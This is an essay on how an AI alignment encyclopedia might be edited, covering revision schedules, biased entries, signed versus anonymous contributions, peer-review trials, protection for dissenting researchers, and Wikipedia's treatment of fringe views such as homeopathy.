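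Müller's entry shows the problem in a neighbouring subject. It first appeared in April 2020, according to the University of Leeds' *Dr Vincent Müller publishes Stanford Encyclopedia Article on Ethics of AI*, and the current text dates from early 2026. Müller thinks more was probably published on the subject between those dates than in all the time before, and warns that the choice of literature will be "more prone to errors" as a result. However, Müller thinks the 2020 version's way of organising the debates has held up reasonably well.

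An alignment editor can set different revision schedules for different parts of an entry. In an entry on corrigibility, the definition and main arguments may need revision only every few years, while a section on how current models respond to shutdown attempts may need it every three months. Revising everything every three months isn't realistic, since an encyclopedia with 300 entries would have to referee 1,200 revisions a year. A specialist could write and sign the parts that change slowly, while a staff editor signs and dates the part that changes quickly and sends it to a single referee.

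Every part of an entry should show when someone last checked it. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy doesn't post publication dates. That may do little harm to an article on Descartes, but readers of an undated article on AI systems couldn't tell whether "current models" meant this year's or those of 2021.

### When an entry favors its author's side

Leiter Reports' *Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy Now Hosting Intelligent Design Propaganda* (2012) complained that Alvin Plantinga's entry on religion and science gave readers no sense of how scientists and philosophers had received Michael Behe's case for intelligent design. Plantinga, a Christian philosopher, had presented that case as serious and important.

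Plantinga also used the entry to present his own argument that a person who accepts both evolution and naturalism has a reason to distrust human reasoning. *Notes to Religion and Science* (Plantinga 2010) extends the argument to another version of naturalism. The blog Right Reason recommended the entry to people interested in the argument, in a post called *Plantinga's latest word on the EAAN*. An editor should take this kind of praise as a warning, because an entry that people recommend as the best statement of its author's own theory probably isn't a neutral survey.

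In January 2017 the encyclopedia replaced the entry with a new one by Helen De Cruz. The accompanying editor's note, which C C (2017) copied to a science forum in *SEP*, gives no reason for the change, so the complaint may have had nothing to do with it, but readers had the old entry for more than four years after the complaint was made. That version is still in the archives as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Religion and Science*. The editors still replace authors this way, most recently with Sytsma, Reuter and Willemsen (2026) for *Experimental Philosophy*.

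Omissions are easier to catch before publication. For an entry on corrigibility, the editor can choose one referee who rejects the author's view and ask for the best published arguments that the draft leaves out. This works better than asking whether the draft is fair, because a missing argument is easier to check than an impression of unfairness. The author then has to add each argument or explain to the editor why it doesn't belong.

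Authors can also look for omissions themselves, but it matters whom they ask. The Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy commissioned an entry on AI ethics from Stuart Armstrong, an AI safety researcher. In *The ethics of AI for the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy*, Armstrong (2020) asked readers of the Alignment Forum what the entry should cover. One reader's suggestions included the reader's own paper. Asking in public is a good idea, but an author who asks only on the Alignment Forum will mostly hear from people who already take AI risk seriously.

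A whole encyclopedia can lean to one side even if no single entry does, and counting citations is a simple way to check. In *The 378 Most-Cited Contemporary Authors in the SEP*, Schwitzgebel used about 208,000 lines of bibliography to count how many entries in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cite each philosopher. David Lewis came first, cited in 307 entries, or about 17% of the total. Schwitzgebel warns that the encyclopedia's own editors may rank too high, because they tend to commission entries on topics they have worked on and authors may feel pressure to cite them. If 60% of the entries in an alignment encyclopedia cited Yudkowsky, and few cited anyone who doubts the risk, its editor would need to find out whether the literature is equally lopsided.

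### Late authors and missing entries

Many authors don't deliver on time. The Internet encyclopedia warns its editors that a promised article "could languish on the reserved list for years", during which nobody else can write it. It tells editors to ask whether the author is still interested, propose a new deadline six months away, and note how many extensions the author has had. If the author has lost interest, the topic becomes available to other authors. An alignment editor should set shorter deadlines and might allow only one extension.

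An overdue revision is harder to handle, because the entry is already online and readers may rely on it. Retiring the entry protects them from old information but leaves them without an entry. I think it's better to first put the date and a short warning at the top, then look for someone to take over. The original contract should allow for this. Stanford's authors keep their copyright but license the encyclopedia to publish versions that its editors have modified. With a similar license, a successor could revise the text and sign it as a second author instead of starting again.

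Some topics never get an author. After three decades, the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Desired Articles* still includes Hegel, determinism and the philosophy of science. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also lists topics it wants to cover but hasn't assigned. When Leiter Reports asked philosophers in 2019 what the Stanford encyclopedia lacked, they named Freud, racism and Marxism, among many others. Paul Russell counted 37 entries on feminist philosophy but none on Lenin or Gramsci, and concluded that the encyclopedia had a narrow idea of what philosophy is. The count doesn't prove this, since philosophers in English-speaking universities may write more about feminism. But readers can't take the complaint to the authors, who are each responsible only for their own entry. The editors are responsible for the list of topics, so they should sign it too.

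Subjects that fall between specialties are especially easy to miss. Charles Pigden, another contributor to the 2019 discussion, suggested that philosophers neglect recent work on whether facts can imply values because it is too technical for ethicists and too ethical for logicians. Alignment has the same difficulty. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Editorial Board* lists seven editors for metaphysics but has no heading for AI, and only two people cover the nearest subject, ethics and information technology. An alignment encyclopedia would need editors from machine learning, philosophy and economics to avoid similar gaps.

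The Internet encyclopedia finds that younger scholars accept invitations more often, and that searching recent dissertations is the most effective way to find a specialist. Scholarpedia tried pairing younger scholars with established experts. Izhikevich (2012) announced that people could nominate themselves as authors if existing curators sponsored them, so that a student could write an article with a leading expert. This could suit alignment, where a doctoral student may have more time than a senior researcher and know the latest experiments better.

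Entries on positions that few people in the field hold are the hardest to commission. If no sceptic agrees to write about the case against AI risk, the only willing author may be someone who thinks that case is wrong. The editor can accept that author, but should pay a sceptic to check the draft and print the sceptic's name beside the author's, along with any objections the sceptic still has. If no sceptic will check the draft, the editor can publish a short unsigned entry that lists the main sceptical papers and states their conclusions with in-text attribution, with a note that the editor is still looking for an author.

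## How signing changes what authors write

An author who signs an entry on corrigibility knows that colleagues, critics and future employers may read it and ask for reasons. Psychologists call this expectation accountability. It can make people think harder, but also say what their audience wants to hear. The effect depends largely on who the audience is and when people learn they will have to answer to it.

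### When having to justify a view improves it

In a 1980s experiment on accountability, the psychologist Philip Tetlock asked people to write down their thoughts on controversial social issues. Some expected their answers to stay private, while others expected to justify them to a liberal, to a conservative, or to someone whose politics they didn't know. Those who knew the other person's politics shifted their stated views toward that person's, and those who expected to face someone with unknown politics considered more sides of the issue and how the arguments related to each other.

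According to Psych Safety's *Accountability*, Tetlock assumed that people generally want to keep the approval of those they answer to. The easiest way to do that is to agree with them. If their views are unknown, it is safer to prepare for objections from every direction.

The timing of accountability also matters. In another experiment, participants judged a murder case from written evidence. Those who learned only after reading it that they would have to justify their judgement gave too much weight to what they had read first, as people tend to do, while those who knew beforehand mostly avoided this mistake. Tetlock and two colleagues later found that people who had already committed themselves to a position responded to accountability by defending it, coming up with more reasons why they were right and their critics were wrong.

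*Accounting for the effects of accountability* (Lerner and Tetlock, 1999) reviews research on when accountability makes people more self-critical. It works best when people learn they will be accountable before they form an opinion and don't know the audience's views. It also helps if the audience is well informed, cares about accuracy, and judges how people reached a conclusion more than the conclusion itself. Tetlock told Julie Beck of *The Atlantic* that accountability nearly always influences decisions, "but it's not always good".

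Professionals also adjust to their audience. *Do the Right Thing* studied staff from several advertising agencies in a simulated meeting about an advertisement. Accountability sometimes led them to stress what the people they answered to would find acceptable, even when other information was more accurate. Hall (2015) lists other bad effects of accountability found in workplace research, including flawed performance evaluations.

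An alignment author who signs an entry meets few of the helpful conditions automatically, but an editor can supply some of them:

| Helpful condition | Usual situation in alignment | What the editor can do |
|---|---|---|
| The author doesn't know the audience's views | The author knows most of the specialists and what they think | Use referees from both sides and don't tell the author who they are |
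| The author learns of it before forming an opinion | The author has already published an opinion | For a survey, choose someone who hasn't taken a side |
| The audience judges the reasoning | Many readers mainly notice which side the entry favors | Ask referees to assess the choice of sources and arguments |
| The audience is informed and wants accuracy | Specialists are informed, but some want support for their side | Choose referees who have changed their minds in print |

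The second condition is the hardest to meet, because editors look for experts, who have usually already stated their views. Someone who has argued for years that corrigibility is unnatural, and then signs an entry on the subject, is much like Tetlock's committed participants. This prior commitment does less harm in an arguing entry, where readers expect a strong case for one side. In a surveying entry, it may lead the author to try to answer every objection.

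A reference work has one advantage over a forum: its readers may include legislators, journalists and sceptical engineers, so an author can't please them all by agreeing with one group. The editor could tell the author about this mixed readership before writing begins.

### Trials of signed peer review

Most of Tetlock's participants weren't experts writing about their own field. The closest evidence about experts comes from medical journals, which have randomly assigned reviewers to sign their reports or stay anonymous. A review is shorter than an encyclopedia entry and judges a single paper, but like an entry, it requires a specialist to assess other people's work.

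van Rooyen, Godlee and colleagues (1999), in *Effect of open peer review on quality of reviews and on reviewers'recommendations*, ran a trial on 125 papers submitted to the *BMJ*, a general medical journal. For each paper, they asked one reviewer to let the author know who they were and told another that they would stay anonymous. Two editors then scored each review from 1 to 5 without knowing which reviewer had agreed to be named. The named reviewers averaged 3.09 and the anonymous ones 3.06, far short of the 0.4 difference that the team had decided would matter.

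Naming reviewers had a larger effect on whether they agreed to take part. Of the reviewers the journal first invited, 35% declined when told they would be named, compared with 23% when told they would be anonymous. The difference is uncertain, with a confidence interval from almost zero to 24 percentage points. Only nine of the 44 people who declined to be named gave opposition to open review as their main reason.

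In a later *BMJ* trial, *Effect on peer review of telling reviewers*, van Rooyen, Delamothe and Evans (2010) studied 471 reviewers who had agreed to write a report. The paper's author would know who all of them were, and half learned that their signed report might also appear on the journal's website. This made no important difference to quality, but those reviewers spent an average of 182 minutes on the review, compared with 157 for the others. The journal had approached 1,039 people, and 55% declined before anyone knew which group they would be in, so the trial can't show how many declined because of the website.

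The *British Journal of Psychiatry* got a more favorable result in 2000. Of its 322 reviewers, 245 agreed to sign. Their signed reviews scored 3.35 and their unsigned ones 3.14. The signed reviews were also more courteous and took about 24 minutes longer. But reviewers recommended rejecting 18% of papers when they signed, compared with 33% when they didn't. Reviews by people who had refused to sign averaged only 2.78, so an editor who loses such people may not lose the best reviewers.

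*Retrospective analysis of the quality of reports by author-suggested and non-author-suggested reviewers* found a similar gain in quality. Reports at a journal with open review scored about 5% higher than those at a journal with anonymous reviewers. This is weaker evidence because the two journals cover different subjects and use different reviewers.

*Impact of interventions to improve the quality of peer review* (Bruce, Chauvin and colleagues, 2016) combined the trials that compared open with anonymous review. Open review raised the quality of reports by 0.14 standard deviations, which would make the average open review better than about 56% of anonymous ones. It also cut the odds of a reviewer recommending rejection by 44%. If anonymous reviewers would reject 40% of papers, named reviewers would reject about 27%. The effect on rejection varied widely between trials. Nobody checked which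 papers deserved rejection, so the lower rejection rate might reflect fairness as easily as timidity.

For an encyclopedia, the greater leniency matters more than the small gain in quality. An author assessing a famous researcher's argument may write "some have questioned this step" when the step fails. Careful documentation could make this problem harder to notice, because the entry would still look thorough. The scoring instrument in the *BMJ* trials could miss the same problem, because it measured a review's content and tone but not whether its criticisms were correct.

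Editors can probably improve entries more by adding the right referee. Bruce and colleagues found that adding a statistical reviewer improved the final paper by 0.58 standard deviations. This figure comes from two small trials at one Spanish journal and measures the quality of papers, not reviews, so it isn't directly comparable with the 0.14. But a statistician can find a mistake that even a careful medical reviewer would miss, and a machine learning engineer could do the same for a philosopher's entry.

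Both *BMJ* teams warned that their results might not hold in small specialist fields. The journal asked authors and reviewers to report any harm from open review, and received only one report in nearly five years. But its reviewers came from all of medicine, so a reviewer might never deal with the author again. In alignment, a researcher whose paper is criticised may soon be reviewing the critic's grant application.

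### Publishing the review without the name

*The present and future of peer review* distinguishes between signing reviews and publishing them. A journal can publish a report without naming the reviewer. *The effect of publishing peer review reports on referee behavior* (Bravo, Grimaldo and colleagues, 2019) studied 18,525 reviews at five journals and found that publishing reports did not significantly reduce people's willingness to review. However, only 8.1% of the reviewers agreed to have their names published with their reports.

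Voluntary signatures are therefore hard to interpret. *The academic impact of Open Science* reviews a study that found signed reports were 15% longer at journals where signing was optional, but reviewers may have been more willing to sign a report if it was long. *Discovery Stack Pilot demonstrates the feasibility and outcomes* likewise links disclosure with higher scores for a paper's impact, perhaps because people are more willing to sign praise. If an encyclopedia makes signing optional, its signed comments could make the referees seem more favorable than they were.

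An encyclopedia could print its referees' reports anonymously beside an entry. Readers would see the objections to, for example, the claim that corrigibility is unnatural, and the referees would have less reason to soften those objections than if they had signed their reports.

### What people write without their names

Anthony, Smith and Williamson (2009), in *Reputation and Reliability in Collective Goods*, compared registered and anonymous contributors to Wikipedia. They sampled 7,058 contributors to the French and Dutch editions and measured how much of each person's text survived later edits. They expected more of the registered users' text to survive, since people with a username can build a reputation.

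| Number of edits | Text kept, registered users | Text kept, anonymous users |
|---|---|---|
| One | 68% | 74% |
| Two or more | 73% | 71% |

Anonymous people who edited only once did best. Anthony and colleagues suggest that some were experts who improved an article in their own field and left, while others made spelling corrections that nobody had reason to undo. The percentages account for the length of each edit, but they don't distinguish a short factual correction from a short spelling correction.

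Text that survives later edits isn't necessarily accurate, since critics sometimes give up. The measure also credits people with sentences they left alone, because it counts everything in the version they saved. The study does show that useful contributors don't always want recognition, so an alignment encyclopedia should let a passing specialist correct an error without creating an account, supplying a biography or agreeing to answer questions.

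Registered Wikipedia users don't necessarily use their real names. Anthony and colleagues call usernames "cheap" pseudonyms, because a person can drop one and start again. A pseudonym that someone keeps for years has more value, since bad work would damage its reputation.

News comments offer some evidence about stable pseudonyms. *Deliberation and Identity Rules* (Moore, Fredheim and colleagues, 2021) studied the *Huffington Post* as it moved from easy anonymity to stable pseudonyms and then to comments through Facebook under real names. The complexity of reasoning in the comments, estimated from word patterns, rose when the site introduced stable pseudonyms and fell when it introduced real names. The last change also moved the discussion to another platform and probably attracted different people, so real names may not have caused the whole decline. Still, the result is evidence against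 the common belief that more identification always produces better writing.

Names also affect whose opinion prevails. *A randomized controlled trial on anonymizing reviewers to each other* (Rastogi, Song and colleagues, 2024) describes an experiment at a 2022 conference on artificial intelligence. Reviewers first wrote separate reports and then discussed each paper online. Only half could see each other's names. For papers with both senior and junior reviewers, Rastogi and colleagues asked whose original score was closest to the final decision.

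When names were visible, senior reviewers alone were closest to the final decision for 50% of the papers, and junior reviewers alone for 25%. With names hidden, the figures were 40% and 29%. Senior reviewers may sometimes deserve more influence because they know more, and the trial couldn't measure whether the decisions were right. Hiding names didn't make people ruder. A language model rated the politeness of their posts at 3.73 out of 5 without names and 3.71 with them.

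Hiding names doesn't fully prevent conformity. Boudreau's *Field Experiments in the Science of Science* describes two grant competitions in which reviewers scored a proposal and then saw invented scores that supposedly came from anonymous colleagues. When they could revise their own scores, they moved away from the invented ones in only 2 of 761 cases. An encyclopedia editor should therefore collect every referee's opinion before sharing any of them, whether or not anyone signs.

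### Credit as a reason to write

Signing also affects how much people write. A researcher who spends a weekend on a forum post gets comments, and people may bring it up at the next conference, but the same work on an unsigned wiki page brings almost no recognition because few readers will ever find out who wrote it. Wikipedia partly makes up for this with edit histories, awards on user pages and special marks for its best articles, but these depend on a large community that notices them.

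In Anthony and colleagues' sample, 79% of registered users had edited more than once, compared with 45% of anonymous users. Registered users also added more text per edit. Having a username may not have caused these differences, since people who plan to contribute regularly have more reason to register, but the differences fit the idea that heavy contributors care about their standing.

The desire for recognition can also encourage quantity over quality. *Public Good Superstars* (Hergueux, Algan and colleagues, 2024) followed Wikipedia editors for nine years and used experimental games to measure their social motives. Editors who cared more about their social image contributed more, but their contributions were of lower quality on average. Hergueux and colleagues suspect this is because other editors can see the quantity of someone's work more easily than its quality.

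An encyclopedia that ranks contributors by number of entries would probably repeat this problem. It could instead credit work that its editor has checked, with a line such as "Written by A, objections checked by B, experimental section last revised by C." Checking is tedious, and people who do it usually get less recognition than the writers whose mistakes they find.

Reputation can also discourage people. Boudreau reports an experiment at the *Journal of Public Economics*, which told some reviewers that it would publish their names along with how long they took. The share who accepted an invitation to review fell from 67.6% to 61.1%, and those who accepted became only slightly faster. Shortening the deadline from six weeks to four cut the median review time much more, from about 48 days to 36. Adding $100 for meeting the shorter deadline cut the median to 27 days and raised acceptance from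 64.1% to 72.0%.

At another journal, a $250 payment increased the share of invitations that led to a finished review from 42% to 50%, and editors saw no difference in quality. An encyclopedia can therefore use money to recruit people who can't benefit from public credit, which matters most for those who would lose something by signing.

### What signing can cost a dissenter

Some of the people who know most about alignment work for AI companies. An employee who signs an entry criticising their company's safety methods risks losing a promotion, access to research or their job. In October 2026, OpenAI announced that it had fired three safety researchers for a "breach of trust", saying they had broken its policies on sensitive information. The three dispute this and accuse the company of putting its own interests before safety, according to the Associated Press' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers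 in dispute over AI risks* (2026). Writing an entry from published papers is much less serious than discussing confidential work, but a cautious employee may still not want to test what the company will tolerate.

People outside companies are also at risk. A researcher at a nonprofit that raises money by warning about AI could face consequences for signing an entry that says the danger is exaggerated. Junior researchers everywhere depend on senior people for jobs and references. In the survey that accompanied Rastogi and colleagues' trial, respondents ranked six considerations for deciding whether to hide reviewers' names from each other. The highest-rated was whether reviewers, especially junior ones, felt safe expressing an opinion.

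*A Practical Guide for Improving Transparency and Reproducibility in Neuroimaging Research* describes two sites for commenting on published papers. PubMed Commons required signatures, while PubPeer also allowed anonymous comments. Anonymity protects junior researchers who criticise an established laboratory. PubMed Commons closed in 2018 because few people used it, though compulsory signing was probably only one reason for the low use.

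Even a few refusals to sign can distort an encyclopedia. Suppose a field has 20 specialists who accept a claim and 10 who reject it. If 20% of the supporters and half of the critics refuse to sign, 16 supporters and 5 critics remain. Critics then make up 24% of the available authors instead of 33%. The editor would see that 30% of the specialists refused, but might not notice that critics refused at a higher rate than supporters.

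The editor can privately ask people who declined to contribute why they declined and whether they would contribute without a signature. If several critics say yes, the encyclopedia needs a way to use their work.

### Pseudonyms, signed sections and responsible editors

| Arrangement | What readers can learn | Who answers for mistakes | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable pseudonym | What else the person has written under that name | The author, through the pseudonym | Colleagues may work out who it is |
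| Signature on each section | Each author's name, employer and record | Each author, for one section | It gives dissenters little protection |
| Named editor for anonymous contributors | Whatever the editor can safely disclose | The editor | Readers have to trust the editor |

A stable pseudonym lets readers follow an author's predictions and corrections over several years, but it hides the author's employer and funding, which readers need to judge the author's interests. The editor could verify these and print a description such as "works at an AI company", but each added detail makes the author easier to identify. If 40 people could have written an entry and only six of them work at AI companies, that description leaves a suspicious manager with six candidates.

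Writing style can also reveal who wrote an anonymous text. One respondent to Rastogi and colleagues' survey worried that authors could recognise reviewers by comparing their writing. Many alignment specialists have published hundreds of thousands of words online, which anyone could compare with a pseudonymous entry. An editor should tell contributors that a pseudonym may not hide their identity, and could offer to rewrite their prose to make it harder to recognise.

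Signing by section suits an entry that needs several kinds of expertise. In an entry on corrigibility, a philosopher could sign the section on the concept and an engineer the section on shutdown experiments. It can also help an employee who is allowed to describe experiments but not to comment on company policy. But accurate sections can still make a misleading entry, for instance if the introduction mentions only one side. The editor should therefore sign for the introduction, the order of the sections and the omissions.

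The best protection for a dissenter is an editor who knows who they are, checks the work and answers for it publicly. Rastogi and colleagues' trial offers some support for this. In both groups, the people overseeing the discussions could see every reviewer's name, and the reviewers who were anonymous to each other stayed polite. The trial had no group whose names nobody knew, so it can't show whether this oversight was the reason.

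Withholding a contributor's name gives the editor more work. Before publication, the editor should ask about the contributor's employer, funding and personal disputes, and print anything relevant that doesn't identify them. Afterwards, the editor has to answer critics without referring them to the author. Ideally, a second editor would also know the contributor's identity, in case the first leaves or has a conflict of interest. The encyclopedia should keep as few records of that identity as possible.

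Readers don't have to trust an anonymous contributor as much if they can check the sources. Suppose an employee thinks that published shutdown experiments reveal a more serious problem than the employer admits. The editor can read the papers, send the draft to a referee and sign for the result, and a reader who doubts it can follow the citations. If the employee's argument depends on an unpublished internal test, readers have nothing to check, and the editor should leave the argument out, however credible the employee seems.

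## How each format treats minority positions

A dissenter who can safely contribute to a reference work still needs a place in it for the argument. In an unsettled field, an editor who omits a minority position may be keeping the right answer from readers. But most minority positions are probably wrong, so an editor who includes them all will also mislead readers.

### Why an unsettled field needs dissent

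In 1954, the American physician Eddy Palmer reported finding no bacteria in stomach samples from more than 1,000 patients. His staining method showed the relevant bacteria poorly, but most doctors concluded that bacteria don't cause ulcers. Greek authorities fined John Lykoudis, a doctor who treated ulcers with antibiotics anyway. In the 1980s, Robin Warren and Barry Marshall found the bacterium responsible, and won a Nobel Prize for it in 2005.

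The philosopher Kevin Zollman suspects that medicine would have reached the right answer sooner if Palmer's result had spread more slowly, or if a few stubborn researchers had kept testing the bacterial theory. *In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?* (Rosenstock, Bruner and O'Connor, 2017) explains the model behind this idea. Each researcher in a group chooses between an old treatment that works 50% of the time and a new one that works either 50.1% or 49.9% of the time. The new one is in fact better. Researchers who think so use it and share their results with the colleagues they are connected to. Researchers who doubt it use the old treatment, and learn more about the new one only if one of their connected colleagues still uses it.

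Suppose a researcher gives the new treatment to 1,000 patients and it works for 480 of them. A result at least this bad happens about one time in ten, even though the treatment is better. With s successes and f failures, the evidence multiplies the odds that the new treatment is better by

(0.501/0.499)^(s − f) = (0.501/0.499)^(−40) ≈ 0.85

Suppose an unlucky trial lowers a researcher's confidence in a new treatment from 52% to 48%, and she stops using it. So does every colleague who sees the result and was less than about 54% confident. If everyone sees everyone else's results, that one trial may persuade the whole group to give up, and then nobody collects the data that would correct the mistake. If the researchers form a ring, only two neighbors see the result, and the others carry on. In Zollman's simulations, densely connected groups agreed sooner but were wrong more often.

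Rosenstock and colleagues reran the model with groups of 4 to 100 researchers and success rates of 50.1% to 70% for the better treatment. Sparse connections helped only when learning was very hard, with few researchers, little data and nearly equal treatments. If the new treatment worked 55% of the time, fewer than one in a thousand trials of 1,000 patients would produce under 500 successes, so sharing results slowly would only delay the right answer.

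Whether chatbots flatter users is probably easy to settle by experiment, so an encyclopedia does no harm by spreading a clear result quickly. The dispute over whether corrigibility is unnatural looks harder to settle, because few people work on it and each piece of evidence is weak. If an encyclopedia endorses one side, the few researchers who might have tested the other answer may choose another project.

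Evidence from real research also suggests that close-knit groups can be unreliable. *Social Connection Induces Cultural Contraction* (2018) describes a study of published claims about how drugs affect genes. When a few scientists had collaborated on several of the papers behind a claim, those papers tended to use the same methods and cite the same literature, and the claim was much less likely to replicate. *Conformity in Scientific Networks* (2018) reviews a model in which people may repeat what others say instead of what they believe. In the model, stated opinions carried especially little information when everyone was linked to one central person. This is a reason for caution in a field where many people read the same few writers.

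A consensus can be more convincing if some people still disagree with it. John Beatty and Alfred Moore argue in *Should We Aim for Consensus?* (2010) that good deliberation gives a conclusion its authority, and that a minority the others can't dismiss improves the deliberation. The dissenters can accept a statement as the group's position because they think the group reached it fairly, while saying openly that they don't believe it. Demanding unanimity would give them a reason to keep quiet. An alignment entry could apply this by reporting that nine of twelve reviewers accept a claim and that the other three reject it but consider the entry's account of their objection fair.

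Making room for dissent has drawbacks, though. A patient who reads that experts disagree about homeopathy might put off effective treatment. A company that reads a long case against AI risk might skip a safeguard it needs. Space is also limited, and 20 minority positions with 5% of an entry each would leave none for the majority. An editor has to choose, and could start with positions whose defenders have an argument the majority hasn't answered, or a prediction that may still come true.

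### How homeopathy lost its defenders on Wikipedia

*Rule Ambiguity, Institutional Clashes, and Population Loss* (Steinsson, 2023) examines how English Wikipedia's treatment of fringe views changed between 2001 and 2020. Steinsson took 63 articles on subjects that people have linked to pseudoscience, conspiracy theories or extremism, and sorted each article's lead (its opening section), as it stood at the end of each year, into one of five categories. Skepchick's *Study* gives the wording for the homeopathy article.

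| Category | How the lead treats the fringe view | Homeopathy article |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Fringe normalization | As legitimate, with no criticism | No year |
| 2. Teach the controversy | As one side of an active dispute | From 2001: a "controversial system of alternative medicine" |
| 3. False balance | Stresses the critics' expertise and evidence but lets defenders answer | From 2006: "regarded as pseudoscience" |
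| 4. Identification of the fringe view | Cites a scientific consensus against it but still gives defenders space | From 2013: "the scientific community regards homeopathy as a sham" |
| 5. Proactive fringe-busting | States the critics' position as fact and gives defenders no space | From 2015: "Homeopathy is a pseudoscience" |

Across the sample, article leads moved towards the bottom of this scale, and none became friendlier to the fringe view. Newer articles tended to start further down. Wikipedia had a neutrality rule throughout, so Steinsson looked for the cause of the shift in how editors interpreted the rule.

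The rule was vague enough to support two readings. One camp, which Steinsson calls anti-fringe, wanted to rely on the strongest sources and repeat their findings as fact. The pro-fringe camp wanted a wider range of sources and attribution for every disputed claim. On the homeopathy page, its members wanted to include rebuttals from homeopathic organizations and to present studies' findings of no benefit as opinion.

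Wikipedia's anti-fringe camp won several early disputes. Arbitrators in cases on climate change in 2005 and pseudoscience in 2006 punished editors from both camps, but mostly pro-fringe ones. Experienced editors, many of them anti-fringe, then wrote guidelines on reliable sources, fringe theories and medical sources. In 2017, editors voted to stop using the *Daily Mail*, a British tabloid, as a source for statements of fact, and over the next four years they did the same for 38 more sources.

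Each victory made the next one easier. The winners stayed and gained experience, which helped them argue from the rules and become administrators. They could also take turns reverting. Under the three-revert rule, five editors can undo a change 15 times in a day, while a lone opponent can restore it only three times without risking a ban. Once editors accept the *New York Times* as reliable but not the *New York Post*, a disagreement between the two newspapers no longer counts as a dispute that the article has to describe.

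Some pro-fringe editors fought on until they were banned, some adapted to the new reading of the rule, and others left or edited much less. One editor with about 65,000 edits complained that administrators treated editors unequally because of their politics, and that disputes over contested pages went to whichever side had more editors. To check whether the pattern held beyond the 63 articles, Steinsson sampled heated votes on how the neutrality rule applies to fringe topics and traced what the voters did afterwards. Pro-fringe voters left at a higher rate, and many of them had been among the most prolific editors.

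A small difference in how quickly editors on each side leave can decide a dispute even if no one changes their mind. Steinsson notes that a proposal on Wikipedia usually needs about two thirds of the votes to pass. Suppose 60 editors want to state a claim as fact and 40 want to attribute it, so the minority can block the change. If 10% of the majority and 20% of the minority leave each year, about 44 and 20 remain after three years, and the majority can change the article with 68% of the votes.

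Steinsson also considers other explanations. The events of 2016, such as Donald Trump's election, came too late to explain a change that had been under way for years. New editors probably didn't cause it either, because experienced ones made them adapt or leave. Many editors kept voting the same way for long periods, which suggests that changes of mind weren't the main cause.

*The Signpost*, a newspaper written by Wikipedia volunteers, found the evidence ample but noted that Steinsson published the classification of articles and not of individual editors, so nobody else can check which camp each editor was in. Steinsson's definitions also combine opposition to pseudoscience with liberal politics, and support for it with conservatism, without much justification, so a conservative editor who dislikes homeopathy fits neither camp. The review adds that Greenstein and Zhu had earlier found Wikipedia's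 political articles moving from left to right, mainly because people created new ones with a Republican slant.

### Would the same process remove a minority that was right?

Steinsson's sample can't be used to answer this, because it consists of articles on subjects known for fringe ideas. On homeopathy, the editors who left were defending a treatment that doesn't work. A better test would take views that were unpopular when an article began but later won acceptance, and measure how long the article took to reflect the change.

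The process doesn't depend on who is right. Experience, numbers and control over sources help whichever camp wins early. Far-right administrators won on Croatian Wikipedia, which had the same core rules. The Signpost makes a similar point about Steinsson's suggestion that Trump critics who retire from Republican politics leave the party to his supporters.

English Wikipedia's preference for academic sources ties the view that prevails in an article to what scientists currently publish. This protects articles against homeopathy, but it also leads them to repeat scientists' mistakes. If Wikipedia had existed in 1970, an editor who added the bacterial theory of ulcers would have lost the argument, and rightly under Wikipedia's rules, because the best medical sources blamed acid and stress. Warren and Marshall published their findings in *The Lancet* in 1984, but a panel at the US National Institutes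 of Health didn't recommend antibiotics for ulcers until 1994. A careful article might have called the theory a minority view for most of those ten years.

Sanger offers the origin of COVID-19 as a modern example. For the first few years, he writes, Wikipedia's editors either excluded the lab-leak theory or labeled it a conspiracy theory. In June 2025, an article still stated that such explanations "are not supported by evidence", although by his account mainstream scientists considered a leak highly plausible but unproven. The case suggests that a label such as "conspiracy theory" can be hard to remove after the scientific discussion has moved on, though it doesn't show that the minority was right, since the virus's origin remains unsettled.

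An alignment encyclopedia might take even longer to recover. If its editors drive out the people who think corrigibility is achievable, and new experiments then support that view, nobody may be left who wants to correct the entry. Editors can prepare by keeping a public list of rejected claims, with the reason for each decision and the kind of result that would reopen it. For example, they could state there that they will reconsider the entry if two independent teams train systems that accept correction even when it conflicts with the systems' other goals. Editors should also ask people who leave why they are leaving, and check whether most of them come from one side.

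### Sanger's alternative and Sanger's ban

Sanger argues that Wikipedia should stop taking sides in disputes. As a general rule, he would give competing views roughly equal space, and he says editors shouldn't completely remove even extreme minority positions. Editors could cite a much wider range of sources, including some blogs and tweets, if they attributed any claim that others dispute. They could still report that astronomers consider the flat Earth theory pseudoscience, but not call it that in Wikipedia's own voice.

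When every view gets equal space, the minority's share depends on how people divide the views. If an entry covers one majority view and one minority view, each gets half. If the minority splits into three schools, the entry has four views and the minority gets three quarters of the space. Sanger accepts that space could depend on each view's support when there are many competing opinions, but he calls this an imperfect solution and prefers equality as the general rule.

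Sanger's advice on labels is more useful. He thinks that saying a view belongs to a small minority often tells readers what they need to know without ruling on the view. In an alignment entry, an editor could write "a small minority of researchers hold that..." instead of "the discredited idea that...". The editor would need to have counted the researchers who hold the view, and to say which group of researchers the count covers.

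Sanger would also accept the competing articles he has proposed, which resemble Arbital's alternative versions of a page. He thinks they have a better chance of being adopted than his equal-space rule, because Wikipedia's current editors could keep their own version, whereas the rule would require them to change how they write or leave.

Wikipedia's editors mostly reply that the existing rules can produce balanced articles. Britta Gustafson, who has edited the site since its first year, argues in Techdirt that due weight makes editors look for better sources when somebody disputes a claim, which improves the article. She admits that this takes skill and patience, and that less popular articles don't consistently get the attention they need. Someone defending a minority position may give up after months of arguing over one sentence, even if the rules would eventually have supported the change.

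Sanger returned to Wikipedia in autumn 2025 and proposed a WikiProject, or organized group of editors, to promote what he called intellectual diversity. In June 2026, while editors were debating whether to make it official, he shared a link to the discussion with his 91,000 followers on X, according to 404 Media's *Wikipedia Cofounder Larry Sanger Banned From Site for ‘Canvassing’*. Wikipedia calls it canvassing when someone selectively invites people likely to take their side. An administrator told 404 Media they had warned Sanger about similar behavior two months earlier.

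Editors banned Sanger on June 22. *An exclusive club* (Bri, Smallbones and colleagues, 2026) reproduces the closing statement, which recorded a "clear consensus" for the ban. Participants generally agreed that he had canvassed outside Wikipedia and was not there to build the encyclopedia. Many also thought his actions amounted to calls for "outing", or revealing the identities of anonymous editors, which is a serious matter on Wikipedia because some governments have jailed editors. Milder penalties, such as bans from certain topics or discussions, had significant support but didn't reach consensus.

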